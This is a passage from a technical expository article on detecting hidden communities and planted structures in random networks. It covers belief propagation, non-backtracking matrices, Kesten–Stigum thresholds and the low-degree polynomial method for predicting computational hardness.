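3. Adjust for the people Ann has no link to. Each missing link is very weak evidence, so one correction, shared by everyone, covers them all. It stops the whole network from drifting into a single community.
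4. Repeat until the messages settle. Then combine the messages from all of Ann's neighbours, including Bob, and give her the likelier label.

With $a=5$ and $b=1$, a neighbour who certainly belongs to the first community multiplies Ann's odds of belonging to it by 5. A neighbour with a 60% chance of belonging multiplies them by 1.31, so two such neighbours raise Ann's probability from 50% to 63%. A neighbour at exactly 50% leaves her odds unchanged. One round of these updates takes time proportional to the number of links.

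If every message is exactly 50%, they all stay there, so the algorithm's result depends on what happens to small deviations. A neighbour at $50\%+\varepsilon$ moves Ann by about $\lambda\varepsilon$. When the neighbours' deviations have random signs, the $d$ contributions partly cancel, and their sum has typical size $|\lambda|\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. Ghandali (2026), in *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, derives the growth factor $|\lambda|\sqrt{d}$ and reproduces it in simulations to within 0.006 for $d\lambda^2$ up to 1.3.

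If the deviations instead lean towards the true communities, Ann's neighbours have a net majority of about $d\lambda$ on her side. Each moves her by $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the lean grows by a factor of $d\lambda^2$ per round. In the network with $a=5$ and $b=1$, random deviations grow by a factor of 1.15 per round and the true pattern by 1.33. In a network of a million people, a random start contains the true pattern by chance, at a strength of about one in a thousand. At these rates, the true pattern would be as large as the random deviations after about 48 rounds. With $a=4$ and $b=1$, the factors are 0.95 and 0.90, so both kinds of deviation die out and every message returns to 50%.

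That return to 50% is useful because, on a purely random network like Moore's, belief propagation settles at 50% for everyone instead of outputting a division that arose by chance.

The observer usually doesn't know $a$ and $b$. Decelle and colleagues estimate them by alternating between running belief propagation with the current values and recalculating the values from the resulting probabilities. Ghandali proves that when the messages are all at 50%, the recalculation leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, so the procedure doesn't correct an initial guess that is too low. To avoid this, Decelle and colleagues try several starting values and keep the solution that fits best.

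### Walks that never turn straight back

A simpler method uses the second eigenvector of the adjacency matrix to separate two communities. It works down to the threshold in a dense network, but the few people with unusually many links make it fail in a sparse one.

*Spectral redemption* (2013) illustrates the failure with $a=5$, $b=1$ and 4,000 people. In theory, the communities should produce an eigenvalue of 3.5, just outside the range of random ones, which ends at $2\sqrt{3}\approx 3.46$. But a person with $D$ links produces an eigenvalue of at least $\sqrt{D}$, regardless of the communities. In a network of a million people with these settings, about 16 people have 13 or more links, and $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.6$ is already above 3.5. The corresponding eigenvectors concentrate on these people and their immediate neighbours. The problem gets worse as the network grows, because larger networks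 contain people with even more links. Removing these people doesn't solve it, because that throws away information and can break a sparse network into pieces.

The large eigenvalues come from walks that go back and forth. A walker at the centre of a star with $D$ points can repeatedly step out to any of them and return, with $D$ choices every two steps. *Spectral redemption* removes these walks by forbidding the walker to return along the link it has just used. Its non-backtracking matrix has a row and a column for each direction of each link. The entry for the pair $(u\to v,\ w\to x)$ is 1 if $v=w$ and $x\neq u$, and 0 otherwise. On a star, a walker that reaches a point has nowhere to go, so the star contributes only zero eigenvalues.

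The matrix has a leading eigenvalue of $d$ and, for two communities, a second eigenvalue of $(a-b)/2=d\lambda$. Almost all the others lie within $\sqrt{d}$ of zero. The second eigenvalue lies outside this range, and reveals the communities, when $d\lambda>\sqrt{d}$, which is the Kesten–Stigum condition again. This holds for $a=5$ and $b=1$, where $d=3$, $d\lambda=2$ and $\sqrt{d}\approx1.73$. It fails for $a=4$ and $b=1$, where $d=2.5$, $d\lambda=1.5$ and $\sqrt{d}\approx1.58$, so the second eigenvalue can't be distinguished from the others.

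To label each person, the algorithm adds up the second eigenvector's entries over all the links pointing to that person and uses the sign of the total. In simulations in *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), this is nearly as accurate as belief propagation. The results are similar because, for small deviations, a round of belief propagation amounts to multiplying by $\lambda$ times the non-backtracking matrix, apart from the shared correction. Unlike belief propagation, the spectral method doesn't require the values of $a$ and $b$.

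Link counts often vary more in real networks than in the block model. To account for this, *Spectral redemption* replaces $d$ in the threshold with the average number of other links a person has when reached by following a link. This average is $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle-1$, where $k$ is the number of links per person. The adapted formula assumes that a few extremely well-connected people don't dominate the average.

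### From a prediction to proofs

Decelle and colleagues derived the threshold using the cavity method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. They predicted that fast recovery is possible above the threshold for any fixed number of communities. They also predicted that, when people favour their own group, recovery below the threshold is impossible with up to four communities. With five or more, they expected a range below the threshold where recovery is possible but not in polynomial time.

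Mathematicians then spent more than a decade proving these predictions. Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025) trace the steps in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*. For two communities, Elchanan Mossel, Joe Neeman and Allan Sly proved that recovery is impossible below the threshold. They and, separately, Laurent Massoulié found fast algorithms that provably work above it. Charles Bordenave, Marc Lelarge and Massoulié then proved that the non-backtracking matrix works. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that fast recovery is possible above the threshold for every fixed number of communities.

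Most of these algorithms count walks or paths. Belief propagation itself has been harder to analyse, and Mossel and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they still couldn't do it for this problem. Researchers now study how accurate recovery can be, as well as whether it is feasible. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* (2026) addresses accuracy when an adversary alters the network.

Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that fast algorithms fail below the threshold when there are five or more communities. The main evidence is that the low-degree polynomial method rules out a large family of algorithms.

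### How many communities it takes to create a gap

With two communities there is no gap, because the statistical and computational thresholds coincide. To see why a larger number makes a difference, return to the tree and let $x$ measure how much the exact labels $r$ steps away reveal about the centre. When $x$ is small and each person has many links, one further step changes it to approximately

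$$d\lambda^2x+c\,(q-4)\,x^2,$$

where $c$ is positive. With three communities the second term is negative, so just below the threshold the information dies out. With five or more the second term is positive. Just below the threshold, a small amount of information still dies out, but a large enough amount sustains itself.

This difference creates the gap. An exhaustive search can look directly for labellings with the right numbers of links within and between communities, whereas belief propagation has to build up from almost no information, which it loses below the threshold. Mossel and colleagues note that on trees, for any number of communities, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is exact if the observer knows only how many distant people have each label or sees the distant labels through heavy noise. Below that threshold, only the precise arrangement of accurate labels carries information.

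With four communities the second term vanishes, so smaller effects decide the outcome, and it can depend on the average number of links and the sign of $\lambda$. The state of knowledge for block models is:

| Communities | People favour their own community | People favour other communities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No gap | No gap |
| 3 | No gap when $d$ is large; conjectured for all $d$ | No gap when $d$ is large; conjectured for all $d$ |
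| 4 | No gap when $d$ is large; conjectured for all $d$ | No gap when $d$ is large; recovery possible below the threshold for some small $d$ |
| 5 or more | Recovery possible below the threshold; conjectured to need more than polynomial time | The same |

Mossel and colleagues proved the entries for three and four communities at large $d$, meaning $d$ above some constant that the proof doesn't specify. The proof builds on *Reconstruction for the Potts Model* (Sly, 2011), which settled the three-label case on regular trees with many branches and showed that the threshold is not exact for five or more labels. The result also corrects *Spectral redemption*, which had placed a hard regime at three or more communities when people favour other groups.

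The exception for four communities is known more precisely on the tree. Mossel and colleagues prove that when the number of branches follows a Poisson distribution, as it does in the block model, the distant labels remain informative somewhat below the threshold whenever $d$ is less than about 22.27 and $\lambda$ is negative. Physicists had predicted the same limit on $d$, and they expect the exception to disappear above it.

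In October 2026, a result on these cases appeared in the collection announced by OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Fortnow lists it under probability as "Exact three- and four-state reconstruction thresholds and four-state tree capacity". A "state" is a label, and reconstruction means inferring the label at the centre of a tree from distant labels. Mossel and colleagues proved that impossibility on trees carries over to networks. Therefore, wherever the exact threshold on a Poisson tree equals the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the block model has no gap, even when people have few links. That would turn the conjectured entries for three communities, and for four that favour their own members, into theorems. The result does not apply to five or more communities, where the open question is about computation.

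From five communities up, the gap widens quickly. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities* (Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) gives the predicted statistical threshold for $q$ communities as $d\lambda^2$ of order $(\log q)/q$, which is far below 1 when $q$ is large. In the extreme case where nobody links to their own community, formulas from Decelle and colleagues give a statistical threshold of roughly 920 links per person for 100 communities, while the known fast algorithms need about 9,800.

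Exhaustive search also takes much more computation here than for a planted clique. A network of 1,000 people with five communities has about $10^{699}$ possible labellings, and the number grows exponentially with the number of people. In Ghandali's simulations of the hard range with five communities, belief propagation stayed near the true labels when it started from them, but every algorithm that started without information about the labels did no better than chance.

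### More communities than √n

So far the number of communities has stayed fixed while the network grows. If each community has a limited size, as a family or a work team does, their number has to grow too. Chin and colleagues study $q=n^{\chi}$ communities, with $\chi$ between 0 and 1. They prove that when there are fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ communities, a fast algorithm works above the Kesten–Stigum threshold and low-degree polynomials fail below it, as with a fixed number. When there are more than about $\sqrt{n}$, counting non-backtracking walks can find the communities even below the threshold.

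Detecting that communities exist becomes easy even earlier. A random network with three links per person contains about 4.5 triangles on average, whatever its size. Communities add about $(q-1)(d\lambda)^3/6$ more, which grows without limit as $q$ increases.

For recovery, take two people and count the non-backtracking walks of length $k$ between them. There are about $d^k/n$ by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d^k/n}$. If the two people share a community, there are about $q(d\lambda)^k/n$ more. Dividing this signal by the standard deviation gives the ratio that Ghandali derives:

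$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{n}}\,(d\lambda^2)^{k/2}.$$

With fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ communities, the first factor is below 1, so the ratio can exceed 1 only if it grows with the length of the walk, which requires $d\lambda^2>1$. With more than $\sqrt{n}$ communities, the first factor is above 1, so the ratio can stay above 1 for short enough walks even if it shrinks with every step.

The walks can't be too short either, because two members of the same community must have a reasonable chance of being joined by one at all. Choosing $k$ so that $d^k$ is about $n$ gives strangers about one walk by chance and gives members of the same community about $q\lambda^k$ extra. The extra number exceeds 1 when

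$$d\lambda^{1/\chi}>1.$$

For $\chi=1/2$ this is the Kesten–Stigum condition, and for larger $\chi$ it is weaker. Chin and colleagues' theorem requires the left side to exceed a constant times $(\log d)^2$, so it guarantees an improvement only when $d$ is very large. In Ghandali's simulations, for $\chi$ up to 0.7, the smallest workable $\lambda$ scaled with $d$ as predicted.

Mutual friends provide a more familiar example in a denser network. Suppose a million people form 10,000 communities of 100, which is ten times $\sqrt{n}$ communities. Two people share a link with probability 0.3 inside a community and 0.001 otherwise. The Kesten–Stigum quantity $d\lambda^2$ is about 0.87, which is below the threshold. But two people from the same community have about ten friends in common, compared with about one for people from different communities. A list of everyone who shares at least eight friends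 with a given person will contain about three quarters of the other 99 members of that person's community and about 15 outsiders. Counting mutual friends for the whole network takes about $10^{12}$ steps, or less than 20 minutes at a billion steps per second.

The best pattern to count depends on how dense the network is. Mutual friends, which are paths of length two, suit a network where the link probability between communities is about $n^{-1/2}$, as in this example. Carpentier and colleagues prove that slightly larger cliques or longer paths are best at certain other densities, up to logarithmic factors, and that long paths are best only in the sparse networks that Chin and colleagues studied. They also prove that low-degree polynomials fail below the new threshold at every density, up to logarithmic factors.

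Their follow-up, *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025), supplies patterns to count at the densities in between. Each pattern is built from a loop by replacing every vertex with several copies, joining all the copies of neighbouring vertices, and then attaching the two people being compared at evenly spaced points. These counts have no obvious connection with eigenvector methods, which suggests that an observer looking for many small groups shouldn't rely on those methods.

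### Knowing some labels in advance

Sometimes the observer already knows which communities a few people belong to, perhaps from a survey. Knowing even one person's community helps the observer tell which recovered group is which. Whether the known memberships also improve recovery depends on the threshold and the number of communities.

Suppose there are two communities with $a=4$ and $b=1$, and the observer knows the labels of 1% of the population. About $0.01\,d^r$ of the people $r$ steps from any given person have known labels, and each reflects that person's label with strength $\lambda^r$. Their combined evidence, measured as a squared signal-to-noise ratio, is about $0.01\,(d\lambda^2)^r$, or $0.01\times 0.9^r$. The sum over all distances is only 0.09. With a tenth as many known labels, it would be 0.009. Varun Kanade, Elchanan Mossel and Tselil Schramm proved the general version for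 two communities, that a small amount of label information makes no real difference to recovery below the threshold.

With $a=5$ and $b=1$, the same calculation gives $0.01\times(4/3)^r$, which increases with distance. The total passes 1 within 12 steps, after which the noise shared by the known people keeps it from growing much more. Known labels therefore help classify distant people as well as close neighbours, so an observer can use only local calculations, without finding an eigenvector of the whole network.

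Something similar happens when each person gives a weak hint about their own community, such as a list of interests. *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs* (2026) analyses algorithms that combine these hints across links. Below the threshold, the influence of everyone beyond a given distance shrinks geometrically with that distance, so collecting hints from further away soon stops helping.

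With five or more communities, known labels can help an algorithm recover the communities in the hard regime. Below the threshold, a small amount of information about the communities fades as the algorithm runs, but a large amount persists, and known labels can supply enough. Using belief propagation and the cavity method, Pan Zhang, Cristopher Moore and Lenka Zdeborová found that accuracy can jump when the fraction of known labels passes a critical value. The algorithm goes from doing slightly better than chance near the people whose labels are known to labeling much of the network correctly.

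The fraction of labels that must be known falls as the number of communities rises. Kanade, Mossel and Schramm proved that any fixed fraction, however small, makes fast recovery possible once there are enough communities. This is because matching labels are less likely to be a coincidence when there are more communities. With two communities, two people near Ann whose labels are known will often match by chance. With 1,000 communities, a chance match happens only once in 1,000 times, so if their labels do match, Ann very probably belongs to the same community.

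## Predicting where fast algorithms stop

The low-degree polynomial method predicts a model's computational threshold by calculating how much low-degree polynomials of the data can reveal about the hidden structure. Researchers can therefore use it on a new model without waiting decades to see which algorithms fail. It grew out of work by Boaz Barak and colleagues on planted clique, and Samuel Hopkins developed it into a general method in his 2018 thesis.

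### The likelihood ratio and its second moment

The method starts from the likelihood ratio, $L(A)=P_1(A)/P_0(A)$, where $P_1(A)$ and $P_0(A)$ are the probabilities of the observed network $A$ under the planted and null models. The average of $L$ over null networks is always 1. If $L$ is close to 1 on almost all of them, the two models produce the same networks about equally often, and no test can tell them apart.

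The second moment of $L$ measures how far it strays from 1. Subtracting 1 gives the variance of $L$ under the null model, which statisticians call the chi-square divergence:

$$\chi^2=E_0[L^2]-1.$$

Mao proves that the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test add up to at least $1-\tfrac12\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For a planted clique of 30 in a network of a million people, $\chi^2$ is about $4\times10^{-7}$, so the two probabilities add up to at least 0.9997.

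A large second moment doesn't guarantee that a good test exists, because very rare cases can produce it. Suppose the planted model gives an ordinary random network 99.9% of the time and a network with every pair linked the other 0.1%. A test can detect only the second case, yet the second moment is enormous. Researchers therefore often remove rare cases from the planted model before calculating the second moment. Choi and colleagues do this for cliques of random size, where rare, very large cliques would otherwise dominate the result.

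### Keeping only the low-degree part

The likelihood ratio gives the best possible test, but computing it for planted clique means counting all the $k$-cliques. The low-degree method measures how much of the likelihood ratio a simpler function can capture.

Let $x_{ij}$ be $+1$ if persons $i$ and $j$ share a link and $-1$ if they don't. For a set $S$ of pairs, the signed pattern $x_S$ is the product of their signs, and its degree is the number of pairs in $S$. The triangles and trees that Kunisky and Mao count are examples. If each link in the null model is a fair coin toss, every pattern has mean 0 and variance 1, and different patterns are uncorrelated.

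Together with the constant 1, these patterns can build any function of the network. Among three people, for example, the function that equals 1 when all three share links and 0 otherwise is

$$\tfrac18(1+x_{12})(1+x_{13})(1+x_{23}).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives a constant, three single links, three products of two links and one triangle.

A polynomial of degree $D$ is a weighted sum $f=\sum_S c_S x_S$ of patterns with at most $D$ pairs each. Its planted mean differs from its null mean by $\sum_S c_S E_1[x_S]$, and its null variance is $\sum_S c_S^2$, leaving out the constant in both. The low-degree advantage is the largest difference in means that such a polynomial can achieve, measured in null standard deviations:

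$$\mathrm{Adv}_D=\max_{\deg f\le D}\frac{E_1[f]-E_0[f]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_0[f]}},\qquad \mathrm{Adv}_D^2=\sum_{1\le|S|\le D}\bigl(E_1[x_S]\bigr)^2.$$

The second formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the best polynomial weights each pattern in proportion to its planted mean. If $D$ is large enough to include every pattern, the sum equals $\chi^2$. For smaller $D$, the sum is the same quantity computed using only the part of $L$ of degree at most $D$. Wein also counts the constant polynomial, which adds 1 to the square.

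A polynomial achieves strong separation if, as the network grows, the difference between its means under the two models becomes many times larger than its standard deviation under either one. We could then test for structure almost without error by reporting it whenever the polynomial's value is above the midpoint of the two means. If the advantage stays bounded, no polynomial of degree $D$ achieves strong separation. Weak separation requires only that the difference be at least a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, but if the advantage shrinks to zero, no polynomial of degree $D$ achieves even this.

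Failure to separate doesn't quite rule out a test, because a polynomial's values could be erratic and still fall on the right side of some cutoff most of the time. Wein calls excluding this possibility an important open question, but he knows of no natural problem in which it makes a difference.

### Why degree log n stands in for polynomial time

The number of terms in a polynomial of fixed degree grows as a fixed power of $n$, so a computer can evaluate the polynomial in polynomial time. Counting links takes degree 1, and counting triangles takes degree 3. But many fast algorithms, including eigenvector methods, need a degree that grows with the size of the network.

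The sum of the $p$-th powers of the eigenvalues of the sign matrix $A$ is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the signs, because it equals the sum, over all closed walks of $p$ steps, of the product of the signs along each walk. In a random network of a million people, the eigenvalues are at most about 2,000 in size, so this sum is at most about $10^6\times2000^p$. A planted clique of 3,000 people creates an eigenvalue of about 3,330. Its $p$-th power alone exceeds that bound when $(3330/2000)^p$ is more than a million, which happens at about $p=27$. For a trillion people and a clique of 3 million, the ratio is the same and $p$ is about 54. Squaring the population doubles the degree, so the degree grows like $\log n$.

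Polynomials can also approximate other methods, such as message passing. One round of message passing is roughly a polynomial of fixed degree, so a fixed number of rounds is too. Some versions need about $\log n$ rounds. Nobody has proved in general that polynomials of degree about $\log n$ can approximate those versions, though Wein expects that they can.

The method's central assumption is that if every polynomial of degree about $\log n$ fails, so does every polynomial-time algorithm. A polynomial of that degree can have $n^{O(\log n)}$ terms and no fast way to evaluate it, so the condition covers some polynomials that a fast algorithm couldn't use. It also leaves out some functions of high degree that are quick to compute, such as the determinant of a matrix. The method assumes that these functions don't help with natural noisy problems, but the general conjecture has counterexamples.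 To be safe, researchers usually try to rule out degrees somewhat above $\log n$, such as $(\log n)^{1+\varepsilon}$.

Degree $D$ corresponds to a predicted running time of about $n^D$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. In sparse principal component analysis, for example, the task is to detect a direction of unusually high variance that involves only $k$ of $n$ variables. When the signal is too weak to detect from eigenvalues, the best known algorithms take time of about $e^{k^2/n}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Wein reports a proof that polynomials of degree much below $k^2/n$ fail in this regime.

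To apply the method to a new model:

1. Rescale each observation so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the null model.
2. Calculate the planted mean of the product of the observations in each pattern.
3. Group the patterns by shape and count how many of each shape the data contain.
4. Add up the squares of the planted means over all patterns with degree slightly above $\log n$ or less.
5. Find the signal strength at which this sum stops being bounded, and check that some low-degree polynomial really succeeds above it.

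The check in the last step matters because a large advantage may come from rare cases, and because the failure of low-degree polynomials is weak evidence of hardness if they also fail where fast algorithms work.

### The calculation for a planted clique

The calculation is simplest if each person joins the clique independently with probability $k/n$, so that the clique has about $k$ members. Consider a signed pattern whose links touch $v$ people. If all $v$ joined the clique, every sign is $+1$, so their product is $+1$. Otherwise, at least one sign is still a fair coin toss, and the product averages zero. The planted mean is therefore the probability that all $v$ joined, $(k/n)^v$.

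There are $\binom{n}{v}$, or about $n^v/v!$, ways to choose the $v$ people. Let $N_v$ be the number of patterns with at most $D$ links that touch all of them. Then

$$\mathrm{Adv}_D^2=\sum_{v}\binom{n}{v}N_v\left(\frac kn\right)^{2v}\approx\sum_{v}\frac{N_v}{v!}\left(\frac{k^2}{n}\right)^{v}.$$

The quantity $k^2/n$ is below 1 exactly when $k$ is below $\sqrt n$. For a million people, the smallest patterns contribute these amounts:

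| People in the pattern, $v$ | Patterns for each set of people, $N_v$ | $k=100$ | $k=1{,}000$ | $k=3{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 41 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0000007 | 0.67 | 490 |
| 4 | 41 | 0.00000002 | 1.7 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 768 | 0.0000000006 | 6.4 | 380,000 |

The top row is for the test that counts all the links. For a clique of 3,000, this test's squared advantage is 41, so its advantage is 6.4 standard deviations and a polynomial of degree 1 succeeds. For a clique of 100, each additional person makes the contribution much smaller, and the sum is barely more than its first term.

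But the number of patterns grows roughly like $2^{v^2/2}$, so it eventually catches up. For a clique of 100, the squared advantage stays near 0.00005 up to degree 60 and passes 1 at about degree 80. The patterns that raise it above 1 have around 25 people. By comparison, the natural logarithm of a million is about 14.

For a clique of size $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, adding one person to a pattern of $v$ people multiplies its term by $n^{-2\varepsilon}$ but allows up to $2^v$ new ways to link that person to the others. The new links can outweigh the shrinking factor only when $v$ is of order $\log n$. Patterns with few links per person are too rare to help earlier, so roughly $(\log n)^2$ links are needed. Mao proves that the squared advantage shrinks to zero for every degree of smaller order than $(\log n/\log\log n)^2$, which is well above $\log n$.

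This bound does not extend to degrees of order $(\log n)^2$, because a polynomial of that degree can count cliques. The number of 40-person cliques is a sum over all sets of 40 people, in which each term multiplies 780 link indicators, one for each pair, so the polynomial has degree 780. A random network of a million people almost never contains a clique of 40, whereas a planted clique of 100 contains about $10^{28}$ of them. The only known ways to compute this count take quasi-polynomial time, as the correspondence between degree and running time predicts. Many other hard problems require a degree that is a power of $n$, so Wein describes planted clique as among the easiest of the hard problems.

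### The same calculation for communities

Suppose there are two communities. As before, $d$ is the average number of links per person, and $\lambda$ measures how informative a link is about labels. The null model links each pair with probability $d/n$. The rescaled observation for a pair is its link indicator minus $d/n$, divided by the indicator's standard deviation, which is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Its planted mean is $+\lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ if the two people share a community and $-\lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ if they don't.

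If a pattern has a person with just one link, that person's label is equally likely to make the product positive or negative, so the planted mean is zero. Trees therefore contribute nothing, and the simplest patterns that do contribute are closed loops. Going round a loop, the labels change an even number of times, so the signs cancel and a loop of $\ell$ people has planted mean $(\lambda^2d/n)^{\ell/2}$. The network has room for about $n^\ell/(2\ell)$ such loops, and together they contribute

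$$\frac{n^\ell}{2\ell}\left(\frac{d\lambda^2}{n}\right)^{\ell}=\frac{(d\lambda^2)^\ell}{2\ell}$$

to the squared advantage. This grows with the length of the loop when $d\lambda^2>1$ and shrinks when $d\lambda^2<1$, which is the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

For $a=4$ and $b=1$, $d\lambda^2$ is 0.9 and loops of all lengths contribute about 0.5 in total. For $a=5$ and $b=1$, loops of 20 people contribute about 8 and loops of 50 people about 18,000. A full proof also has to handle patterns made of several separate loops, where the contributions of the single loops multiply, and patterns with more links than people, where the contribution shrinks by a factor of about $n$ for every extra link.

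Below the threshold the advantage is bounded but doesn't shrink to zero, so the calculation rules out only strong separation. With $a=4$ and $b=1$, a network with communities has 3.2 triangles on average, compared with 2.6 for one without, so the triangle count gives slight evidence of communities however large the network is.

With $q$ communities, a loop contributes $(q-1)^2$ times as much, which doesn't change the threshold when $q$ is fixed. The prediction is therefore the same for two communities, where no method can detect them below the threshold, and for ten, where unlimited computation could still detect them just below it. According to Wein, this was the first sharp threshold that researchers reproduced with low-degree polynomials. The predicted running time jumps from polynomial to nearly exponential just below the threshold, whereas for planted cliques it increases gradually.

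### When detection is easy and recovery is hard

The advantage measures only detection, which can be much easier than recovery. In the planted submatrix problem, every pair among $n$ people has a noisy measurement with standard deviation 1, and the mean is higher by $\mu$ for pairs within a hidden group of about $k$ people.

With a million people, a group of 10,000 and $\mu=0.05$, the group adds 2.5 million to the total of all the measurements. That total varies by about 707,000 by chance, so it alone gives good evidence that a group exists. But a member's measurements add up to only 500 more than an outsider's, and each person's total varies by 1,000 by chance. The leading eigenvector starts to reveal the group when $\mu$ exceeds $\sqrt n/k$, which is 0.1 here. Message passing lowers this threshold to about 0.061, and an exhaustive search would need only about 0.047.

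Detection is easy here, so a large advantage doesn't indicate whether recovery is easy or hard. Changing the null model helps only partly. *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (Schramm and Wein, 2020) shows that even when the null model has the same means and correlations as the planted data, there is still a range in which detection is easy and recovery seems hard. Hopkins and David Steurer had tried scoring a polynomial by how well it matches the hidden membership, relative to its typical size on null data. When detection is easy, a polynomial can score high simply by being large on all planted data.

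Schramm and Wein therefore use no null model. They let $x$ be 1 if a given person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and ask how accurately a polynomial of degree $D$ can estimate it from planted data:

$$\mathrm{MMSE}_D=\min_{\deg f\le D}E_1\bigl[(f-x)^2\bigr].$$

Ignoring the data and always answering $k/n$ gives an error of $\frac kn(1-\frac kn)$. Recovery is hard for degree-$D$ polynomials if none of them does appreciably better.

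This is harder to calculate than the advantage, because hidden structure makes the patterns in planted data correlated. Schramm and Wein use Jensen's inequality instead. They average the polynomial over the possible hidden groups before squaring it, which gives a lower bound on its typical size. The resulting equations can be solved one pattern at a time. The bound should be nearly tight in the hard regime, where low-degree polynomials depend almost entirely on the noise.

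In their bound, a pattern counts only if it is connected and includes the person in question, since other patterns carry no information about that person. This explains the difference between the two tasks. For detection, a single link anywhere counts, and all the single links together contribute about $\mu^2k^4/(2n^2)$, or 12.5 in the example. For recovery, the main patterns are trees that include the person. Adding a person to the tree multiplies the contribution by about $e\,\mu^2k^2/n$, where the factor $e$ comes from the growing number of trees. This multiplier is 0.68 in the example, so larger trees contribute less and less.

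The factor reaches 1 at $\mu=\sqrt{n/e}/k$, the limit for message passing. Schramm and Wein's main theorem covers groups much larger than $\sqrt n$ and locates the threshold only up to logarithmic factors. Even polynomials whose degree is a small power of $n$ do essentially no better below this threshold than always answering $k/n$, while some polynomial of fixed degree recovers the group almost perfectly above it.

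*Spectral recovery of a planted triangle-dense subgraph* (2026) applies the same approach to another structure, a hidden group with unusually many triangles. Low-degree polynomials fail to recover groups smaller than about $\sqrt n$, while an exhaustive method can partly recover groups of order $\log n$.

Jensen's inequality can give too weak a bound, because averaging over hidden groups cancels terms that matter. Youngtak Sohn and Wein later found a sharper method, which treats the hidden labels as extra data. It gives exact constants, including the Kesten–Stigum threshold for recovering communities, and rules out polynomials of degree as large as a power of $n$. The method requires finding special solutions to a large system of equations, which is difficult in complicated models.

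Two newer approaches aim to be simpler. One, from *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (Carpentier, Giancola and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the patterns so that they are nearly uncorrelated in planted data when the signal is weak. The calculation then resembles the one for detection, and it identifies the best patterns to count. The method works even when the groups have exactly fixed sizes, but it generally doesn't give sharp constants.

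*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* instead turns recovery back into a detection problem. A randomly guessed group resembles the true one with only exponentially small probability, so an algorithm that recovers the group would give a test with a very low false-alarm rate. Such a test requires the advantage to grow exponentially. In the planted submatrix example, the advantage is large enough for detection but far smaller than this test requires. For this example, the argument predicts a running time of about $e^{1/\mu^2}$ in the hard regime, up to smaller factors in the exponent, which matches the best known algorithms. This conclusion assumes that the low-degree prediction holds for the related test, whereas the bounds on $\mathrm{MMSE}_D$ are theorems about polynomials.

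### Which hidden shapes produce a gap

Choi and colleagues compared how easily many hidden shapes can be detected, using the same kind of measurements among $n$ people, with the average raised by $\mu$ on the links of the hidden shape. Leaving out logarithmic and other slowly growing factors, the smallest detectable values of $\mu$ are:

| Hidden shape | With unlimited time | With fast algorithms | Gap |
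|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect matching (everyone paired off) | $1$ | $1$ | No |
| Spanning tree | $1$ | $1$ | No |
| Path or cycle of $k$ people | $1$ | $1$ | No |
| Star with $k$ people | smaller of $\sqrt n/k$ and $1$ | the same | No |
| Clique of $k$ people | smaller of $n/k^2$ and $1/\sqrt k$ | smaller of $n/k^2$ and $1$ | Yes |
| $\gamma$ separate cliques of $k$ people | smaller of $n/(\gamma k^2)$ and $1/\sqrt k$ | smaller of $n/(\gamma k^2)$ and $1$ | Yes |
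| Thick cycle or path, length $\ell$, thickness $\Delta$ | smaller of $n/(\ell\Delta)$ and $1/\sqrt\Delta$ | smaller of $n/(\ell\Delta)$ and $1$ | Yes |

The fast algorithms in the table are simple. One looks for a single unusually large measurement, which works when $\mu$ is about 1, or more precisely of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. Another adds up all the measurements. A third, used for stars, looks for the person with the highest total. For the shapes with a gap, the claim that no fast algorithm does better depends on the low-degree prediction.

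To see what makes the difference, draw two independent copies of the hidden shape and let $X$ be the number of links they share. The squared planted mean of a pattern depends on the probability that both copies contain it, so the whole second moment depends only on $X$:

$$E_0[L^2]=E\bigl[e^{\mu^2X}\bigr],\qquad 1+\mathrm{Adv}_D^2=E\left[\sum_{j=0}^{D}\frac{(\mu^2X)^j}{j!}\right].$$

The second expression keeps only the first terms of the exponential series. A gap can arise when the second moment comes mostly from very rare, very large overlaps, because the exponential magnifies them far more than the shortened series does.

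Consider a clique of 1,000 among a million people, with $\mu=0.2$. Two independent copies coincide with probability about $e^{-7900}$. When they do, they share 499,500 links and the exponential is about $e^{20000}$, which makes the second moment enormous. This case contributes practically nothing to the shortened series for degree 20, and the squared advantage is about 0.02. The clique raises the total over all links by only 0.14 standard deviations, but an exhaustive search would detect it, since that requires $\mu$ of only about 0.18.

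If the hidden structure is a path of 1,000 links instead of a clique, two copies coincide with probability about $e^{-13800}$. When they do, they share only 1,000 links, so the exponential is $e^{40}$. This is far too small to offset the low probability, so the rare case no longer matters.

The shapes differ in how many links each person adds. A clique of $k$ people has about $k^2/2$ links, so when two copies share one more person, they share many more links. In a path, tree or matching, each extra person adds about one link, and looking at single measurements is nearly as good as examining the whole shape. A star also has about one link per person, but trying every possible centre is quick.

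Thick cycles show the change from one case to the other. A thick cycle has $\ell$ people in a circle, each linked to everyone within $\Delta$ places. With $\Delta=1$ this is an ordinary cycle. As $\Delta$ grows, neighbouring people form cliques, and the exhaustive search can look for one of these cliques. For a million people, $\ell=5{,}000$ and $\Delta=100$, the two entries in the table are 0.1 and 1.

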